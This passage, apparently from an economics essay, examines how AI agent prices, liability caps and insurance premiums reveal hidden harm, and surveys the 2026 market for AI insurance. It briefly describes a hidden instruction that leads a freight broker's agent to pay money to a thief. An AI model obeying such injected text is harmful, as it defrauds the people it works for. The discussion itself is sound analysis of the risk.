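It makes sense that copyright suits come first. A customer knows when it has been sued, and the developer chose the training data, so the two sides are less likely to argue about who caused the problem. Losses from prompt injection are harder to detect, and the customer's own settings may be partly to blame. The broker shouldn't treat a copyright indemnity as a sign that an agent is safe in other ways, any more than a data protection label shows that carriers aren't paying commissions.

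Standard business terms also often cap the seller's liability at what the customer paid over the previous year. At $6 per task and 1,000 tasks a month, the broker pays $72,000 a year. Under that cap, if a $100,000 payment were stolen, the broker would lose at least $28,000, even if the seller accepted full responsibility.

A large buyer could ask every bidder for two prices, one with full compensation for harm and one without. In the earlier auction where harm only transfers money, the scrupulous seller's lowest bids would be $8 and $7, and the ruthless seller's would be $8 and $3.50. The gap between each seller's lowest bids would equal the harm it expected to do. A ruthless seller could hide its expected harm by quoting $8 and $7 too, so the buyer shouldn't rely on the gap alone. It would be safest to buy with compensation, if the seller is rich enough to pay it and the buyer can detect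 the harm.

### When an insurance premium is more informative than a price

An AI agent's price can fall because chips became cheaper, but cheaper chips don't reduce the losses an insurer expects to pay for. A premium for the right kind of coverage is therefore a more direct measure of hidden harm than the agent's price.

The agent that sells for $6 per task causes $1 of harm per task if its maker does the safety work and $6 if it doesn't. An insurer that knows which is true and charges 30% more than the losses it expects would charge $1.30 per task in the first case and $7.80 in the second. The agent and its insurance would together cost $7.30 or $13.80, compared with $11 for the clerk. The broker and the accountant can then make the same decision even if they disagree about why the agent is cheap.

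An insurer can also afford tests that no single buyer would pay for. If it spends $300,000 auditing an agent that 1,000 of its customers use, the audit costs $300 per customer. But a competitor could see the resulting premium and match it without paying for an audit. This is the Grossman–Stiglitz problem again, and an insurer can avoid it only if it keeps its quotes private or competitors can't tell what the quotes are based on.

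Even good insurers will disagree about the harm, and buyers usually take the lowest quote. Suppose three insurers estimate the harm at $3, $5 and $7 per task, and $5 is correct. The insurer that estimated $3 wins the customer, so the premium understates the harm. Similarly, the most optimistic buyers set the price of freight agents. With insurance, though, the insurer pays for the mistake instead of the customer, provided it remains solvent and the policy covers the loss.

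A premium can also overstate the harm. Suppose 10,000 companies each face a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. If their losses are independent, about 100 will make a claim each year, and the insurer needs little money in reserve beyond the $10 million it expects to pay. If holding that reserve costs 8% a year, the premium would be only slightly above $1,000 per company, ignoring other costs.

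Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model and their agents all fail together, on average one year in a hundred. The expected loss is still $1,000 per company, but the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion at once. Keeping that much capital available raises the premium to about $8,300. A buyer who took this premium as an estimate of average harm would overestimate that harm more than eightfold. But the premium would be a good indicator of how much damage a shared failure could do, which neither the agent's price nor an ordinary test of one agent would show.

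### The AI insurance market in 2026

Much of the industry is trying to avoid this risk. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a company's work, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Most customers hadn't checked whether they were still covered.

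Erin Kenneally makes a similar point in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), saying that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are covering it. The article also reports that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk, so Kenneally would benefit if they wanted more of it. But if the 92% figure is roughly right, an insurer that gives discounts for these controls is probably basing part of its premium on the wrong things.

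An insurer's decision to exclude AI from a policy is hard to interpret as a sign of danger, because the insurer may expect large losses, may not know what to expect, or may fear that many customers will claim at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that led to thousands of losses. An insurer with this concern might refuse to cover a widely used model even if the model was safer than its competitors.

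Other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a think tank's warning in September that this could lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims. The customer finds out whether it has coverage only after a loss. The insurer may not have considered AI when setting the premium, so the premium may contain no information about it.

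Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack and that agents now raise new questions. If a hidden instruction causes the broker's agent to send money to a thief, the agent makes the payment with permissions the broker gave it, and nobody has to break into the broker's computers. A policy that pays only for unauthorized access might not cover this loss, so its premium could be low because it excludes the most likely harm.

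Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the startup Armilla began offering coverage for AI failures through insurers at Lloyd's of London. The company behind the AIUC-1 certificate also arranges insurance for AI agents. Combining certification with insurance could make a certificate more trustworthy, because the insurer loses money if the certifier approves a dangerous agent. A certifier that only collects fees doesn't have this reason to be careful.

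Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block harmful actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Monitoring would reduce moral hazard and show how often agents attempt something harmful, including attempts that never cause a loss. A premium based on such records could be quite informative about safety. But Harbor had raised only $10 million by October, which would cover little of the losses if many customers' agents failed at once.

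Insurers generally quote AI coverage case by case, and few premiums are public, so nobody outside the industry can yet compare premiums across models as Bonás and colleagues compared token prices. Even a full list of premiums would be hard to use, because a premium might be low because the agent is safe or because the policy excludes most of what could go wrong.

Insurers also have little relevant data. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright were prominent among the early losses, while companies that merely use AI, like the freight broker, barely appeared. Such companies may rarely suffer losses, or they may fail to notice them or keep them out of the news.

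The data will remain especially poor for rare disasters. If an insurer covers 300 similar companies for a year and none has a major loss, the true chance of such a loss could still be as high as 1% per company per year, at 95% confidence, but it could also be 0.1% or much lower. For a loss of $10 million, a fair annual premium before expenses would be $100,000 at a 1% chance and $10,000 at 0.1%. A year without a claim gives the insurer little evidence about which premium is right.
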